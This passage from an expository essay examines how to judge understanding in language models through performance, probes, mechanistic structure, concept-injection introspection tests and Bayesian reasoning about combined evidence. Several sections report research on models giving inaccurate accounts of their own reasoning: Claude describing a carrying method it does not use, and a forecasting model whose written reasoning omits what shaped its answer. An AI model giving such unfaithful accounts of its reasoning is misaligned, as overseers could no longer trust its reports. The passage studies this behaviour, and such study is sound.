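Kumar and colleagues tested the objection that the trained network may contain orderly features that show up only when researchers describe its activations with different axes, as happened with Othello-GPT. They changed the axes and also varied many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, and the Picbreeder network still changed in meaningful ways.

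The choice of networks is a bigger problem. Picbreeder's visitors chose among pictures made by altering weights, so networks whose altered copies looked good were more likely to have descendants. The single-weight test therefore measures something close to what the breeding process selected for. The trained network had only one picture to learn, with every pixel in its training data, so its training did little to favor using the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a more unified structure, and leave that experiment to future work.

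The result is also hard to extend to language models, which are much larger, have a different design and learn from more varied data. Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models is mostly behavioural. In April 2025, for example, GPT-4o correctly replaced certain numbers in a list in all three attempts but failed every time to replace certain words in a sentence. The second task may simply be harder, because replacing a word can make the sentence ungrammatical.

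Kumar and colleagues expected fractured representations to do the most harm at the edge of current knowledge, where training data are sparse. GPT-6 Astra's success with unpublished physics calculations is evidence against a strong version of this prediction. The model's internal structure may be less fractured than the skull network's, or fractured structure may be less harmful than they expected.

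In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that orderly structure matters. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct a transformer's activations, and rewarded the transformer for activations that were easy to reconstruct. On a modular division task, a typical transformer with weight decay alone needed about 79,000 training steps to generalise. With the added reward, the median network needed about a twelfth as many. This supports the idea that regular structure helps a network generalise, at least on a small task. The comparison includes only the transformer's own training steps, so the reduction in total computation would be smaller.

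### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to divide understanding in language models into three tiers. A model has *conceptual understanding* when it connects different descriptions of the same thing, as Claude does with its Golden Gate Bridge feature. It has *state-of-the-world understanding* when it also represents facts that connect one thing to another. Some of these facts are fixed, such as the city where the bridge stands, while others change, such as the position on Othello-GPT's board. It has *principled understanding* when it has a compact circuit for the rule that connects many facts. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The modular addition network is their main example of principled understanding, the highest tier.

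That network's principled understanding is very narrow. Its circles have 113 positions, and after training it can't switch to 97, whereas a person who understood modular arithmetic could. Beckmann and Queloz still count this as understanding, but they call it crystallised, in contrast to the fluid kind needed to find a new rule on the spot, as in the ARC puzzles.

The tiers describe mechanisms, and a single model has mechanisms of every quality. Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words such as "plays" and "sport" raise the probability of all sports. The name "Michael Jordan" triggers a separate pathway that favours basketball and suppresses the alternatives.

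Parallel mechanisms can also conflict. Beckmann and Queloz cite research that found a circuit in language models for judging whether an argument is logically valid, and other mechanisms that respond to whether its statements are plausible. The plausibility mechanisms can overwhelm the validity circuit, so a model that has a general rule for judging validity can still give the wrong answer. For example, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument that "some apples are institutions" than a valid argument that all apples are fruits.

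### Whether understanding needs a single rule

Beckmann and Queloz think that a model's mixture of general principles and shortcuts weakens the trust that understanding normally justifies. They say people also use shortcuts, but can override them and look for a few principles that explain many cases. A model's success on a wide range of tasks doesn't show whether it relies on such principles or on many separate heuristics.

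Requiring a single rule would be too strict, however. The modular addition network adds up the results of five rotations, and it would be less reliable with only one. A person who adds 36 and 59 might estimate the total, work out the last digit and check that the two agree. Using both methods is better evidence of understanding than using one, provided the person knows what to do when the results disagree.

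It seems more reasonable to require that the mechanisms together cover the whole target, and that irrelevant details don't determine which one the model uses. The addition mechanisms could meet this standard if they work for numbers of every size. A model doesn't meet the standard if it rejects a valid argument because the argument mentions apples and institutions. Researchers can test a model against this standard without counting its rules, by finding cases where two mechanisms would give different answers and checking which one the model follows.

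### Feasibility in the largest models

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one layer that performs one kind of sum. Beckmann and Queloz report that Anthropic's researchers have now used automated methods to extract circuits from Claude models for more complex tasks, such as planning a poem, making a medical diagnosis and deciding where to break a line. But these methods explain how a model handles particular prompts, and the model may use a different circuit for another prompt.

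Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, now takes a more pragmatic approach. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he writes that his team tests its work on tasks that stand in for safety problems in current models.

Decoding a concept from a large model's activations can show that the model represents a bridge or a contradiction, which is evidence about the first two tiers. Evidence of principled understanding is harder to get, because researchers must trace how the model computes its answer and then check that it uses the same method on new cases.

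## What it means when the measures disagree

Applying two kinds of measure to the same system checks both measures. When they disagree, an investigator has to work out whether the system lacks something or one of the measures is flawed.

### Facts a model stores but doesn't produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared the answers that three small language models produced with what a probe could decode from their activations. They used about 1,700 questions with answers that are hard to guess, such as who wrote a certain book or which company makes a certain vehicle. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and a second language model marked the answers. If the official answer never came up, the researchers added it to the list. They then scored every answer on the list and calculated

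knowledge = correctly ranked pairs ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

A scoring method ranks a pair correctly if it gives the right answer the higher score. Two of the methods used the probability that the model would produce the answer. Another used the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The last was a linear probe, trained on other questions, that scored each answer from the model's activations after the model had processed the question and answer together.

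One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. When asked to check the answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same 98% chance of being right. The probe ranked both acceptable answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones. Gemma's knowledge of this fact was therefore 3/8 by the probability of its answers, 5/8 by its own checking, and 8/8 by the probe.

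The probe did better than every other method for all three models and all four types of question. Its advantage over the next-best method averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Most of the probe's training examples of right answers were the models' own first choices, so training did not push it to favour answers that a model rarely gives.

For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This figure is harder to interpret because some of these successes could be luck. A random ranking would put the right answer first one time in five if there were four different wrong answers, as in the Volvo example, and about one time in 100 if there were 100. The average gap doesn't have this problem, since random scores rank about half of all pairs correctly however many answers there are.

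The probe judged answers that the model had already read, so the experiment compares recognising an answer with recalling it. Under an ability-based account, we can credit a model with the facts it recognises when asked to check an answer, but it is harder to credit it with facts that only the probe can extract, because getting those right takes both the model and the probe. Those facts would not count under most model-based accounts either, if the accounts require a representation to guide behaviour. Gemma, for example, had information about the bus but still answered "BMW".

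A model may also store a hidden fact without understanding it. Gekhman and colleagues point out that knowing that Paris is the capital of France might require knowing that Paris is in France, but they did not test such related facts. Their results are good evidence that a model can store information and still score low on questions about it. Researchers could test whether the model can use that information by strengthening the probe's signal in the model's activations and checking whether it starts to give the right answer.

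### Right answers with the wrong explanation

Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When Anthropic's researchers asked it in 2025 how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions inaccurate descriptions of calculations as one way that models' self-reports go wrong.

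Claude's wrong explanation of how it adds is evidence about its understanding of its own workings, not evidence that it fails to understand addition. Carrying is a valid method, and a pupil who described it would get full marks. Training rewarded the model for correct sums and for text like the explanations people write, but nothing required those explanations to match how the model computed the sums.

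Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest a possible reason for such errors. They found that models have a limited set of internal representations that the models can report and use in reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. If Claude's addition mechanisms belong to the automatic part, Claude can't describe them and can only give a standard explanation.

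In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people, too, often invent explanations of their own behaviour. Someone might add 36 and 59 by adding 60 and subtracting one, but describe carrying the one if a teacher asked how they did it. If understanding arithmetic required people to explain their own methods accurately, many who are competent at it would not count as understanding it.

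When a model's explanation is that it added two numbers by carrying digits, its mistakes can show whether that explanation is accurate. If the correct sum is 95, forgetting to carry would give 85. A method that combines the last digit with an estimate of the sum could also give 105, if the estimate were too high. Many errors of exactly ten in both directions would therefore be evidence against the model's explanation, even without examining its activations.

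Written reasoning can also omit what influenced an answer. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from a forecasting model's prompt. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect on the forecast, the model's reasoning did not change to reflect it. The size of the forecast change correlated at 0.57 with the change in a probe's reading, but at only 0.22 with the change in the written reasoning. When the researchers instead added misleading articles, the reasoning left out their influence only 2.9% of the time. A related, larger model had largely settled on its forecast before it began to reason, so its reasoning was partly a justification of an answer it already had.

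### Testing introspection by injecting concepts

Despite these errors, models may sometimes report their internal states accurately. Introspection is controversial even in people. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some philosophers and psychologists think it is closely related to consciousness, while others call it an illusion.

Purely behavioural tests of language models have given mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests the first model used information an observer didn't have. In another experiment, however, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of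 other models.

Lindsey tested introspection by asking whether a model could detect changes to its own activations. To represent a concept such as bread, he recorded the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He told the model he might inject a thought, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it detected one. The model had to report a thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The order matters because an injected concept makes the model more likely to say the word, and the model could then infer from its own words that something had happened.

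Other researchers repeated the test on open-weight models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) focuses on Gemma 3. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used an older Qwen model and stopped the injection before asking about it. The table gives the main results. Where the researchers compared several layers, each figure is for the best one.

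| Model | Reported an injected thought | Reported and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.3% | – | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, with a document about introspection | 39.9% | – | 0.8% |

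The false-alarm rates are uncertain because they come from few trials. Qwen3 gave no false alarms in Lederman and Mahowald's 30 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Claude gave none in Lindsey's 100 trials, so its true rate is probably below about 3%.

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey found no such effect when he asked Claude unrelated questions. But when Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3 questions that resembled the injection test, it gave many false answers. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. It reported its own injections more often at some layers, so a tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain its reports.

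Lederman and Mahowald also found that models could often detect an injection without identifying the concept. When Qwen3 named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection and identification to largely separate mechanisms in Gemma. Detection is the more interesting ability, because adding "bread" to a late layer naturally makes a model likely to output "bread".

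Like the hidden facts, some of models' ability to introspect doesn't appear in their answers. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues decoded Qwen2.5's later layers, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% before falling sharply in the last two or three layers. Giving Qwen a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states made it far more likely to say yes. The same document made a Llama model less accurate, so failure under a single prompt is weak evidence that a model can't introspect.

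Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, which is that the statements "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials in Lindsey's test. A model that detects anything unusual would therefore do as well as one that detects changes to its activations. In the odds formula, the ratio between these two explanations is 1, however many trials the model gets right.

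To test whether models were detecting injected concepts or reacting to anything odd, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's results, often classified these trials as injections too. They still could not reliably tell the two apart when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options. Success in Lindsey's test could therefore come from a general sensitivity to anything odd. This doesn't show that the models can't introspect, and Singh and colleagues could not test Claude.

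Models can sometimes locate an anomaly as well as detect it. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reports that models could identify which of ten sentences had received an injection up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but only when the injection was in an early layer. They might have done this by finding the sentence with the most unusual activations, without representing that someone had altered them.

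In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated many of these experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". He concludes that other explanations generally weaken the case for introspection, and that researchers with access to the leading companies' models need to show that those models are different.

### Patterns across the three measures

The table below suggests how to interpret each combination of results. Good confidence means both good calibration and good discrimination. Strong structure means that interventions support a general rule for the target, and weak structure means that researchers looked for such a rule and did not find one.

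| Performance | Confidence | Structure | Best-supported reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | Strong | It understands the target, at least in the range tested | Cases well outside that range |
| High | Good | Weak | It has stored answers or shortcuts and can tell when they apply, or researchers looked for the wrong rule | Cases no stored answer covers; probes for other properties |
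| High | Poor | Strong | It has the rule but doesn't recognise its limits, or training rewarded overconfidence | Cases where the rule fails; recalibration |
| High | Poor | Weak | It uses shortcuts or has seen the questions | New questions on which the suspected shortcut gives wrong answers |
| Low | Good | Strong | It has the rule but can't apply it reliably, and can tell when it will fail | Shorter tasks, or the same tasks with tools |
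| Low | Good | Weak | It doesn't understand the target, but can recognise its ignorance | The same questions after teaching |
| Low | Poor | Strong | It has a rule that something prevents it from using, or the test is unsuitable | Strengthening the rule's signal; a different answer format |
| Low | Poor | Weak | It has a misconception or is guessing | A search for a consistent wrong rule in its errors |

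The falling-body program LOOK-UP belongs in the second row if the test covers only its entries. The other program, EQUATION, belongs in the third row if it assigns full confidence to every answer.

A system's classification also depends on the test. The taxi network trained on random routes completed nearly all ordinary journeys but did worse when there were many detours. An examiner who tested it only with detours would have rated its performance lower, even though it had learned the same things.

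A finding of weak structure is the least reliable entry in the table, because researchers may have looked for the wrong property, as they first did with linear probes of Othello-GPT. They can record strong structure without settling every detail of the rule. A network that adds has the same place in the table whether it uses the clock or the pizza method.

### Combining two results

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a network adds with a general rule or with shortcuts that each work for a limited range of numbers. She considers the two equally likely, with odds of 1 to 1. Her behavioural test then shows that the network answers a set of new sums correctly. Her structural test shows that interventions made while it does the same sums have the effects the general rule predicts.

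The following probabilities are illustrative. A network with the general rule would produce each result with probability 0.9. One with shortcuts has a 0.2 chance that they happen to cover all the sums she chose. If they do, it behaves just like the general rule on those sums and also produces each result with probability 0.9. If they don't, it produces each result with probability only 0.1. Overall, the probability of one result from shortcuts is

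0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Either result alone multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.26, or about 3.5. If she multiplied by this ratio twice, she would get odds of about 12 to 1 for the general rule, or a probability of 92%.

That would be a mistake, because both results could have the same cause, a set of shortcuts that happens to cover her sums. She needs the probability of getting the two results together:

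P(both | general rule) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

P(both | shortcuts) = 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.17

The correct odds are 0.81 ÷ 0.17, or about 4.8 to 1, which is a probability of 83%. The second result adds little because the first has already made it likely that any shortcuts cover these sums. If the network uses shortcuts, the probability of the second result rises from 0.26 to 0.65 once she has seen the first.

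Leaked test questions can raise a model's accuracy, its confidence and the agreement between its repeated answers at once, so three good results on a leaked test may be hardly better evidence of understanding than one.

In the addition example, further tests on the same sums could never raise the odds above 5 to 1, because there is a 0.2 chance that shortcuts would pass them as easily as the general rule. The investigator would learn more by testing much larger numbers. If the chance that shortcuts work on the larger numbers is also 0.2, and doesn't depend on whether they work on the smaller ones, a single correct result would raise the odds from 4.8 to about 16 to 1.
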